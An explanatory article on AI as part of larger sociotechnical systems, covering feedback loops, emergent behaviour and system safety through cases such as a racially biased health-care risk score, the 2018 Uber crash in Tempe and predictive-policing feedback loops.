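# AI as part of a larger system: feedback loops, reinforcement and emergent behaviour

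## What systems, feedback and emergence mean for AI

An artificial-intelligence (AI) model, such as the one that turns speech into text on a phone, is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data. Almost everyone who uses a model does so through a product that a company runs. People adapt to the product, and what they do with it often becomes data for the next model. Researchers who study AI as part of a larger system look at the model, the product, the company and the users together. Their central claim is that this system can do harm even when every part has passed its own tests. The ideas behind the claim are older than AI, and engineers developed many of them while working on amplifiers, missiles and aircraft.

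### Components, systems and boundaries

A voice assistant contains a speech-recognition model. This model is a *component*, a part that engineers can specify and test on its own. For example, they can run a *component-level test* by playing it ten thousand recordings and counting the words it gets wrong. In machine learning, such a test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or examples with known answers.

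A great deal surrounds the model. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, use "AI system" for everything that goes into a deployed product, people and organisations included. (AUC, the "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model sorts cases.) An inventory in their spirit for the voice assistant would contain:

- the recordings the company collected, the people who transcribed them, and the software that turns them into training data;
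- the microphone, the app, the servers, and the logs of what users asked for;
- the benchmarks, the staff who choose which score matters, and the managers who approve a release;
- the other firms whose lamps and door locks the assistant operates;
- the household, including guests and children who never agreed to any terms of use;
- sales targets, competitors and the law.

These form a *sociotechnical system*, in which machines, people, organisations and rules jointly produce an outcome. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) similarly defines such systems for AI as technical artefacts, human agents and institutions.

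The *system boundary* is the line between what belongs to a system and what counts as its environment. Analysts choose where to draw it, since nature does not supply one. Donella Meadows (2008) argues in *Thinking in Systems* that no single boundary is the legitimate one, and warns that a narrow one leads to surprises. Her example is a planner who deals with traffic without considering where people settle. The planner builds a highway, housing grows up along it, and the new households fill the highway with cars.

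A very wide boundary can be impractical. The definition in *Unsafe at any AUC* includes cultural beliefs and "political-economic forces", which is useful for listing possible causes of harm but not much help in writing a test. Dobbe offers a more practical rule from safety engineering: include the conditions that affect accidents and that the designers can partly control, then deal with the rest through institutions. The right boundary also depends on the risk being studied. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines the danger that a company loses control of AI that can write to its own codebase and infrastructure, so it draws the boundary around the company developing the AI, which would exclude the kitchen in the kitchen assistant example.

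### Feedback loops and loop gain

A *feedback loop* is a chain of effects through which a system's output changes its later input. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes one in voice assistants. The speech model understands native speakers better than non-native speakers. Some non-native speakers get tired of repeating themselves and stop using the product. The company then collects fewer recordings of accents like theirs, so the next version of the model handles those accents worse, and more people leave. This is a *reinforcing loop*, one that pushes a change further in the same direction.

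How far it pushes depends on the *loop gain*: how much of a change comes back after one trip round the loop. Some invented numbers help here. Suppose 100 people leave, and the loss of their recordings drives out another 50. The gain is 0.5. The departure of those 50 drives out 25 more, then 12 or 13, and the total creeps up to 200 and stops. Counted in units of the first push:

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2

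For any gain *g* between −1 and 1, the sum is 1/(1 − *g*). A gain of 0.9 multiplies the first push by 10 and a gain of 0.99 multiplies it by 100, so when the gain is near 1, an analyst who misjudges it slightly can misjudge the outcome by a factor of ten.

At a gain of 1.1, the sum grows without limit because each return is larger than the one before. The tenth is about 2.6 times the original push and the fiftieth about 117 times. In practice, the growth eventually reaches a limit. An assistant cannot lose more users than it has, and the howl of a microphone held too close to its loudspeaker gets no louder than the amplifier can play. Engineers call this levelling-off saturation.

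A *balancing loop* works against a change, so its gain is negative. With a gain of −0.5, a push of 1 produces a correction of 0.5, which produces a smaller correction of its own, and so on until two thirds of the original push remains. *Thinking in Systems* describes a home heated by a thermostat-controlled furnace as two competing balancing loops. The furnace pulls the room towards the temperature on the dial, heat escaping through the walls pulls it towards the temperature outdoors, and the room settles between them.

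Delay can stop a balancing loop from settling. Suppose a room is 1 degree too warm and a controller removes the whole error it reads each minute. If the reading is current, the error is gone in a minute. If the reading is one minute old, the error runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and repeats forever, because the controller keeps cooling a room that has already cooled. If the reading is two minutes old, the swings grow. With the one-minute delay, a controller that removes only half the error makes the swings die away, and after seven minutes the room stays within a tenth of a degree of the target.

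Delays can enter anywhere in the loop. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that the device carrying out a command may respond late, the process itself may change slowly, and sensors may report only at intervals. A company that learns of failures through quarterly complaint figures and retrains its model twice a year has all three delays.

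Engineers call reinforcing loops positive feedback and balancing loops negative feedback. These terms often mislead people because they describe the direction of the effect, not whether it is good or bad. The accent loop, for example, is positive feedback, but it is bad for everyone in it. Pagan and colleagues found the same confusion in the research literature. One survey uses "negative feedback loop" for the process by which prison cuts people off from finance and so makes them more likely to reoffend, which is actually a reinforcing loop with a harmful result.

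They also warn against equating positive feedback with instability, since saturation can hold a reinforcing loop steady, and negative feedback does not guarantee stability. Their statement that positive feedback always produces instability in linear systems (those where doubling the cause doubles the effect) does not hold for the loop with a gain of 0.5, which is linear and reinforcing but settles. It does hold for a loop that adds to a store that never drains, like interest on a bank balance. At 5% interest, each year's balance is 1.05 times the last, so it grows without end.

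### Where a decision acts back

This kind of arithmetic measures how strong a loop is but doesn't show where to look for one. For machine-learning systems that make decisions about people, Pagan and colleagues classify loops by the part of the pipeline that the decision acts back on. When someone from the population applies for a loan, for example, they have a real capacity to repay, which the lender cannot see, and a credit score, which it can. A model trained on past borrowers turns the score into a predicted chance of repayment, and the lender approves the loan if the prediction clears a threshold. Later the borrower repays or defaults. The decision can affect each of these stages except the act of prediction itself.

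| Kind of loop | What the decision acts back on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system at all | Non-native speakers abandon a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | What the person is really like | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinion |
| Feature | What the system can observe about the person | Repaying an approved loan raises the borrower's credit score |
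| ML model | The data used to train or check the model | An employer learns about the skills only of the applicants it hired |
| Outcome | The result the model was trying to predict | A "high-risk" borrower pays more interest and is likelier to default |

The individual and feature loops are easy to mix up. In university admissions, a student who reads the published criteria and becomes better prepared has changed as a person, which is the individual loop. Taking a course in passing the entrance test changes the score and little else, which is the feature loop. Pagan and colleagues call both cases "adversarial" because the applicant is responding strategically to the decision rule, and they admit that many papers do not make clear which of the two they are modelling.

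Some arrangements look like loops but are not. If a lender could learn whether every applicant would have repaid, including those it rejected, it could keep retraining without creating an ML model loop, because its decisions would no longer determine what it learned. Similarly, an outcome loop exists only if the outcome goes back into the system in some form, for example as training data.

These loops also distort different things. Sampling and ML model loops make the data unrepresentative of the population. Feature and outcome loops can make the measurements misleading. In an individual loop, earlier decisions change the people themselves. The data may still describe them accurately, and better measurement will not undo the change.

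The distortion need not grow. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size and one item to recommend. In the sampling run, one group was on average less interested in the item, users who did not get the recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from the larger group. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps and stayed small. In the feature run, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the error faded as clicks came in. These runs show that a loop can entrench a bias or gradually remove it, but they don't measure how actual platforms behave, because Pagan and colleagues chose the rules.

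Pagan and colleagues' classification covers the examples in the 24 papers they reviewed, and they expect others to extend it. It is designed for pipelines that end in a decision about one person, so it fits lending and hiring well. It fits less well when someone has a long conversation with a chatbot or when two pricing programs react to each other. One application can also contain several types of loop at once, and Pagan and colleagues find all five in lending.

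### Emergence

*Emergent behaviour* is behaviour of a whole system that arises from interactions between its parts and can't be found by examining each part alone. (Machine-learning researchers also use "emergent abilities" to mean skills that larger models have and smaller ones lack, but those are properties of a single component and a separate subject.) Safety engineers consider safety an emergent property. Leveson gives the example of a valve in a chemical plant. An engineer can measure the valve's reliability on a workbench, but can't determine whether it is safe without knowing what it is connected to. Similarly, a speech recogniser that mishears one word in twenty is good enough for setting kitchen timers but would be dangerous for recording drug doses on a hospital ward, even though its benchmark score is the same in both places.

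The accent loop gives a fuller example, again with invented figures. Suppose the model mishears 5% of words from native speakers and 20% from non-native speakers, who make up a fifth of users. Average error is 8%. Half the non-native speakers then leave, and because the model is retrained on fewer recordings of their accents, its error for those who remain rises to 25%. Yet the average error across current users falls to about 7.2%. The model met its specification, the company calculated the average correctly, and the retraining ran on schedule. Someone would have to look at the users, data and model together to see the deterioration.

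Most of science still works by taking things apart and studying the pieces, and Leveson does not want to abolish this method. Her *Engineering a Safer World* explains that it assumes the parts behave the same alone as they do in the whole, are not subject to feedback loops, and have interactions simple enough to handle separately. Using a benchmark score as proof of safety relies on the same assumptions. Kroll and colleagues therefore regard good scores for accuracy, fairness or robustness as necessary but insufficient. Aviation regulators have long acted on a similar view. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete airplanes and engines because, as the computer scientist John Rushby explains in *Emergent Misbehavior*, two parts can each behave correctly while their interaction violates a property that the designers were counting on.

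People in the field disagree about whether emergent behaviour can be explained or predicted. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) defines it as behaviour that cannot be deduced or explained from the behaviour of single components. Kroll and colleagues require only that the description be much simpler at the level of the whole. In an unpublished paper quoted on the blog page *safe by design* (2020), Leveson writes that for engineered systems "it is usually possible to predict the emergent behavior". The same page contrasts her view with that of specialists in human factors and general systems theory who treat emergent behaviour as unknown by definition.

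Leveson's position is more useful, because engineers can do nothing about a hazard that is unknowable by definition. The accent loop also supports her position, since anyone who drew the loop on paper could have predicted the fall in the average. But her argument relies on engineers knowing the design of what they build, and they know a trained model's design only in part. They chose the training procedure but did not write down the resulting behaviour. Her optimism probably applies better to the connections around a model than to the model itself.

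### Where the approach comes from

Systems theory developed between the 1920s and the 1940s (Leveson's accounts differ on the starting date) among scientists whose subjects were hard to understand by studying the parts separately. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy wanted a general theory that would serve several sciences. The mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on control and communication, which led to cybernetics, a field that connected regulation in living things with regulation in machines. Both dealt with what Leveson's book calls organised complexity. Such problems involve too many interacting parts for complete analysis and too much structure for statistics, because averages only work well when the parts are more or less interchangeable.

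System dynamics came next. IEEE's *Systems Thinking* credits it to Jay Forrester at MIT, who modelled the feedback inside organisations and societies. It began in the 1950s as a way to help company managers understand industrial processes. Its best-known product is probably *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study of world population and industry that Meadows co-wrote. She preferred to call feedback "reinforcing" or "balancing" rather than "positive" or "negative".

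System safety, which deals with accidents, came out of American military programmes of the 1950s and 1960s, especially those for intercontinental missiles. The armed forces first tried the usual safety engineering, which focused on components, and didn't notice problems at the interfaces between them until it was too late. Investigators traced a large share of the early accidents to design, operations and management. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, credits the systems approach with much of the fall in aviation accidents since then, but she is its leading advocate, so her claim deserves some caution. Dobbe's 2022 chapter applied her lessons to AI. In 2026, Kroll and colleagues complain that AI developers still put most of their safety effort into better components.

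## How a system can fail when its parts work as specified

Better components prevent accidents caused by faulty components, but Leveson argues that many accidents have other causes. She says engineers overlook this because they treat "reliable" and "safe" as synonyms, although either property can exist without the other. In her book, a part is *reliable* if it meets its specification. A system is *safe* if it avoids losses, meaning outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable, such as a death or a wrecked spacecraft.

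### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

Her book's example of an unsafe system made of reliable parts is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the sensors in the lander's legs gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent, and the software switched off the engines in mid-air. Engineers expected this noise and did not count it as a fault. The programmers had followed their instructions in writing the software to treat a signal from the legs as a touchdown and switch off the engines.

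Uber's self-driving test cars were for a while close to the opposite case, in which a system works although one of its parts is flawed. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving these cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In two, the test car hit something else, once a bent post in a bicycle lane and once a parked car, after the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle. In the last two, a passer-by vandalised a stopped car. None of the 37 involved a car hitting a pedestrian, although the prototype software made no allowance for jaywalking. Operators did meet jaywalkers on the road, and they were responsible for catching the software's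 mistakes. The NTSB concluded that the danger posed by a prototype's limitations depends on the safeguards around it.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that two design features make serious accidents inevitable in some systems.

*Interactive complexity* means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily see or understand at the time. *Tight coupling* means the system has little slack. Steps follow quickly in a fixed order, and staff cannot pause the process or improvise a substitute. Perrow charted a dam as tightly coupled but simple, a university as complex but loosely coupled, and a nuclear plant as both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open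 while a light in the control room suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the command to close had been sent. The operators misread the reactor's state and cut back its emergency cooling water.

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were inherent in the system, rather than frequent. His examples usually begin with several small breakdowns that combine in an unexpected way, whereas Leveson argues that accidents can happen even when nothing breaks.

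The main objection to Perrow's thesis is that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for decades with very few accidents. In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and credited their safety record to constant training, backup staff and a habit of reporting small errors. If good management can prevent accidents this well, the design of a system does not by itself make them inevitable. Perrow's defenders can answer that the accident has not happened yet. That may be true, but it makes the thesis almost impossible to test, since no run of safe years would count against it.

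Kroll and colleagues borrow Perrow's idea that failure is a normal behaviour of a system, but they call it a misconception that disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the *Challenger* explosion came from unforeseeable interactions. They argue that people knew about the hazards beforehand and did not act. Perrow's two conditions still help an analyst decide where to look for trouble, but they are a much weaker basis for predicting that trouble is inevitable.

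### A model that predicted the wrong thing well

A system can also fail without being complex or tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software turns a patient's insurance claims from the previous year into a risk score. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. Cases above the 55th percentile went to the patient's own doctor, who had time to decide whether the programme would help.

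The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, but the hospital wanted to know who was sickest. Sicker patients usually cost more, but American health care spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same illnesses, because Black patients have worse access to care. Among the 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients in the study, Black patients cost about 12% more on average ($8,442 a year against $7,540) but had 58% more active chronic illnesses (1.90 against 1.20).

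At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. If the two groups also cost the same at that score, the health system was spending about a fifth less per condition on the Black patients.

A standard check on such a score is calibration across groups, which asks whether people with the same score *R* have the same average outcome *Y*:

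E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

The equation fails badly when *Y* is the number of illnesses, but the model does well when *Y* is cost. SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides on the study, describes the model's cost predictions as accurate. The model would therefore have passed a test of the model alone against its own target. Greater accuracy would not have helped, because even a perfect forecast of cost would have reproduced the whole gap in spending.

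Black patients made up 17.7% of those the software selected automatically. To estimate the share without the bias, the researchers ran a simulation, described by the health-care research foundation NIHCM, in which they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share rose to 46.5%. When they retrained the algorithm with data on patients' health, the bias fell by 84%, according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*.

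These figures come from one hospital, though Obermeyer and colleagues describe the method as typical of an industry whose tools score roughly 200 million Americans a year. The case is a clear example of a model that meets its specification while the larger system does harm. Kroll and colleagues point out that the developers were explicitly worried about racial bias and still did not notice that their choice of target had built it in.

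### The crash in Tempe

The Uber crash is a less clear example, because some of the parts did perform badly. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat, hit a woman at 39 mph and killed her. She was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, and was not at a crosswalk. KPBS (2019), a public broadcaster in California, names her as Elaine Herzberg.

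The car's sensors detected her in good time. Radar registered an object 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did next:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
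| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Without them it could not work out a direction of travel, so it usually predicted that the object would stay still. When a label lasted long enough, the software applied the usual goal for that label, which for vehicles and bicycles was to travel along their lane. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not included crossing the road away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals.

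The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the pause, the software would check the hazard and the operator could take over, but no alert sounded to warn her. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if braking within a set limit could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently. The system followed this design throughout, and the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

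Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its own system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got a similar result on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

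The operator was the only remaining safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. (The later section on human supervisors discusses why people stop watching a machine that nearly always works.) Until the previous autumn, each car had carried a second person to log unusual events, but Uber removed this person after a tablet made logging easier. Uber also filmed its operators but rarely looked at the recordings, and it had no safety division.

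Several of these decisions look reasonable individually, but together they removed multiple protections and relied on the same person to compensate. Pausing the braking, switching off the Volvo system and removing the second person from the car all depended on the operator watching. Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, so somebody in the company clearly expected them, but the software made no provision for them.

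The classification and path prediction performed badly, even if nobody had specified that they should handle jaywalking. So did the operator, who broke a rule against phone use, and Uber, which supervised her poorly. The sensors, the braking pause, the late alert and the Volvo cut-out all worked as their designers intended. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

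Perrow's account fits the speed of the crash but little else about it. In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, refused to call it an accident because it was "predictable and avoidable". Uber's repairs support his view. Within nine months, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, put a second person back in the car, and rewritten the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash.

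### Where designers stop looking

Both cases involve people who drew a line around a piece of technology and left out something that mattered. Computer scientists do this deliberately. Abstraction, the habit of treating a part as a box with known inputs and outputs, is what makes large programs manageable. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that it misleads when the goal is a social one such as fairness, because the social setting is what the box leaves out. They describe five "traps", to which the examples below are additions:

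- The *framing trap* is to model less than the whole system in which the goal has to hold. The health-care model covered claims and costs but not the unequal access to care that lay behind them.
- The *portability trap* is to move a tool from one social setting to another without asking whether it still fits, as when a hospital ward adopts a speech recogniser built for kitchens.
- The *formalism trap* is to take a mathematical definition for the full meaning of a disputed idea. A score with equal calibration on cost can look fair on paper.
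- The *ripple effect trap* is to forget that a new tool changes the people around it. Operators relax as the car improves.
- The *solutionism trap* is to assume that the answer must be a piece of technology. Uber's tablet did the second operator's paperwork, but it could not watch the road.

The traps overlap. Designers can use them as a checklist, but the list doesn't show how often designs go wrong. As a remedy, Selbst and colleagues propose drawing the boundary to include the people and institutions involved.

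Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reach a similar conclusion about large language models. They focus mainly on misuse, and argue that a model may lack the information needed to identify a harmful request. A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment, but its text can be as ordinary as a reminder about a deadline. The harmful content is on the linked web page, which the model has no access to when writing the email. A model could refuse every phishing request only by refusing to write emails. Similarly, someone can produce disinformation by asking a model for an accurate summary of the news and adding misleading context afterwards.

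Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They would still have experts attack models before release, a practice called red teaming, for early warning of what attackers can now do, but they do not think it can certify a model as safe. They allow exceptions, such as sexual abuse imagery of children, which a model should refuse to produce because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They expect their argument to apply less strongly to accidents and bias than to misuse.

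Narayanan and Kapoor's title is stronger than their argument, and *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) objects to it on roughly those grounds. Cullen argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. This seems right, but it barely weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since they agree that work on models isn't useless. Their argument also depends on how much a model can see. An AI assistant that can open the link before it writes the email has more information than a chatbot that receives one typed request. But a determined attacker can still split the job into innocent-looking pieces, so this access only narrows the gap in information.

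### The case for a fuller specification

A sceptical engineer might blame bad specifications and argue that every system failure would count as a component failure if the specifications were written properly. The health-care model would have failed its test if its specification had required it to predict illness, and Uber's driving software would have failed if its specification had covered jaywalkers.

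Anyone can add a missing requirement to a specification after an accident, but engineers have to write the specification beforehand. Kroll and colleagues observe that a check against a specification is only as good as its author's foresight about how people will use the system. A theory that can identify the faulty part only after an accident is not much use for preventing the next one.

The line missing from a specification also tends to concern other parts of the system. A fuller specification for Uber's braking pause might require the software to wait one second before braking hard unless the operator is looking away, the Volvo system is off and the object may be a person on foot. All three conditions concern things outside the braking software. To write them down, someone has to study how the parts fit together, which the objection was supposed to make unnecessary.

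The objection also doesn't identify a single faulty component, because which one "failed" depends on which specification one decides to rewrite. Uber's simulation suggests that better software would have prevented the crash, and Volvo's suggests that Volvo's own braking system probably would have. The NTSB thought that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

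The objection is stronger for the health-care algorithm. Having the model predict illness instead of cost requires changing only one component, and a change along those lines removed most of the bias. But testing the model against its own target could not have revealed the fault. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by linking the scores to diagnoses and laboratory results that the model was never meant to predict. In practice, engineers need to study the whole system to find out what can go wrong, and then turn what they find into requirements for the parts. Leveson's own method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), works roughly this way.

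### Who answers for a system failure

When a system as a whole causes harm, it may seem that nobody is responsible, and a company could use this to avoid blame. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their position makes responsibility "extremely messy". They suspect that people hold on to the idea of a safe model partly because it would keep liability simple, with the developer paying only if the model breaks its guarantee.

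Narrow explanations, however, can put too much blame on one person. When an automated system does harm, the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having only partial control of the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this, because the operator protects the technology and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. Kroll and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI developers who leave it to front-line staff and customers to keep a product safe.

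The Tempe operator was partly to blame, because she watched television when she had a clear duty to monitor the road. But she had no say in the decisions to delay braking, disable the Volvo's own safety system and leave the passenger seat empty. An inquiry that examined only her conduct would have left all three conditions in place for the next operator.

The NTSB's report on the Uber crash is probably the best reply to the worry that a systems view excuses everyone. Tracing the causes outwards gave the board more parties to hold to account, each for something specific. The board does not assign legal blame, but it addressed each recommendation to a body that could carry it out. It asked the federal road-safety agency to make companies submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary. It asked Arizona to approve tests only after experts had reviewed a plan that covered inattentive operators.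 It asked Uber to finish building a safety management system.

This does not tell a court how to divide the damages. Narayanan and Kapoor believe developers should bear some of the cost when others misuse their models, but they see no legal tool that would make them do so. They do point to a principle from law and economics, the "least cost avoider", which places the duty on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. For the health-care algorithm, that is fairly clearly the developer, which did not create unequal access to care and could not have ended it, but could have chosen a different number to predict. In Tempe the principle applies to both the operator, who could have put down her phone, and Uber, which could have checked its own cameras.

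## Learning from data that the system's own decisions select

The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had medical records for its patients regardless of their scores. A bank has no comparable records for the people it turns away, and an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have worked. In these cases of *selective observation*, the decision determines which outcomes are observed. If those outcomes then train the model behind the next decision, Pagan and colleagues classify the result as an ML model loop.

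Much of the research on this loop concerns predictive policing, in which police use software to decide where to patrol based on records of past crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways for a crime to enter those records. Residents *report* some incidents, wherever officers are, and officers *discover* others, but only where they patrol.

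### An urn with two colours

Ensign and colleagues reduce the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for crimes recorded in A and black balls for crimes recorded in B. Each day, the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. Another ball of the same colour goes into the urn only if the officer discovers a crime there. The officer is not prejudiced and finds crime at its true rate.

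Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate, so that an even split of patrols would be right. The urn settles on a split drawn at random from a beta distribution, Beta(*n*A, *n*B), where *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With 60 red and 40 black, A's long-run share will probably land between 50% and 70%. The crime rate doesn't affect the result. An area with 60% of the balls gets 60% of the visits and so produces 60% of the discoveries, so nothing moves the split back towards even.

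Now let the officer find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If A has a share *s* of the balls, the chance that the next new ball is red is

0.10*s* / (0.10*s* + 0.11(1 − *s*))

When *s* is 50%, this comes to 47.6%, which is A's true share of the crime. But the officer's route follows the ball counts, so once A's share drops to 47.6%, only 45.2% of new balls are red. A's share of the new balls is always lower than its share of the old ones, so its share of the total keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer ends up in B with probability 1.

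That theorem describes a limit, and at these rates the patrols would approach it very slowly. Starting from 100 balls of each colour and leaving chance aside, A's share would take more than 350 years of daily patrols to fall to 40%. The share changes faster when crime rates differ more, when officers find several crimes a day, or when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated such a case using estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California, at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day. The area with the higher rate should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days it ended up with practically all of them.

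### Mixing in residents' reports

Most real systems also use reports, which arrive from both areas wherever the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues give discoveries a weight *w*d and reports a weight *w*r, which add up to 1, and assume that residents report crime at its true rate. Area A's long-run share of the patrols is then

*x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ]

Here λ is A's true share of the crime, 0.10/0.21 or 47.6%. The quantity κ (kappa) compares the weight of the reports with the weighted gap between the two areas' discoveries:

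κ = *w*r(0.10 + 0.11) / *w*d(0.11 − 0.10) = 21*w*r/*w*d

With equal weights, κ is 21, so *x* = 11 − √(121 − 10) = 0.464.

| Weight on discoveries | κ | Area A's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 46.4% |
| 90% | 2.33 | 37.6% |
| 99% | 0.21 | 9.0% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

As Ensign and colleagues emphasise, reports can weaken the loop but never remove it. However, when reports and discoveries have equal weight, the error is only 1.2 percentage points, which a police force would hardly notice. Even for the two Oakland areas, the formula gives the busier one 59.9% instead of 56.7%. The error becomes severe only when discoveries make up nearly all the data.

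So the type of crime matters a great deal. Police learn about burglaries from the victims, but they have to discover drug possession themselves. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) likewise warns that arrests are an especially poor guide to offences that come to light only through a stop and search. It gives a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police in England as an example of a deployed system.

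### Why discarding records helps

In Ensign and colleagues' correction, the officer draws a second ball after each discovery and records the crime only if the two balls differ in colour. An officer who spends 90% of days in A therefore records 10% of the discoveries made there and 90% of those made in B.

Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10%. In 1,000 days, the officer makes 900 visits to A and discovers 90 crimes, and makes 100 visits to B and discovers 10. The correction keeps nine from each. In general, if *s* is the share of visits made to A, new red balls arrive at a rate of *s* × λA × (1 − *s*) and new black balls at (1 − *s*) × λB × *s*, where λA and λB are the two crime rates. Both expressions contain the factor *s*(1 − *s*), so the balls arrive in the same ratio as the crime rates.

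In this example, the filter discards 82 of the 100 records. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, used in survey statistics, keeps every record and weights it by the inverse of its probability of being collected. Both methods adjust the data before they reach the software, so a police force could use either without access to the program's code. Ensign and colleagues tested their filter on PredPol, a commercial program, in 300 simulated one-year runs. The program's forecasts swung widely without settling at the true ratio until the filter was added, after which they hovered around that ratio but were still quite noisy.

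Both methods need every area to have a known, nonzero chance of a visit. A program that always sends patrols to the top of a ranked list gives all other areas no chance of a directed patrol, and weighting cannot recover crimes that nobody was there to see. Ensign and colleagues also acknowledge that their solution may fail if discoveries and reports do not follow the true crime rates. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which districts where victims seldom went to the police got fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their actual crime rate.

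### Simulations of Oakland and Baltimore

PredPol divides a city into boxes measuring 500 by 500 feet and gives each a background crime rate. Every recorded crime raises the forecast for its box by an amount that fades with time, similar to the way seismologists model aftershocks. The company advertised the program as race-neutral because its only inputs are the type, place and time of past crimes.

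Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by the Oakland police. They compared the records with estimates of drug use built from a national health survey and a synthetic population matched to the city's residents. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest. PredPol's forecasts for each day of 2011 would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. They conclude that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

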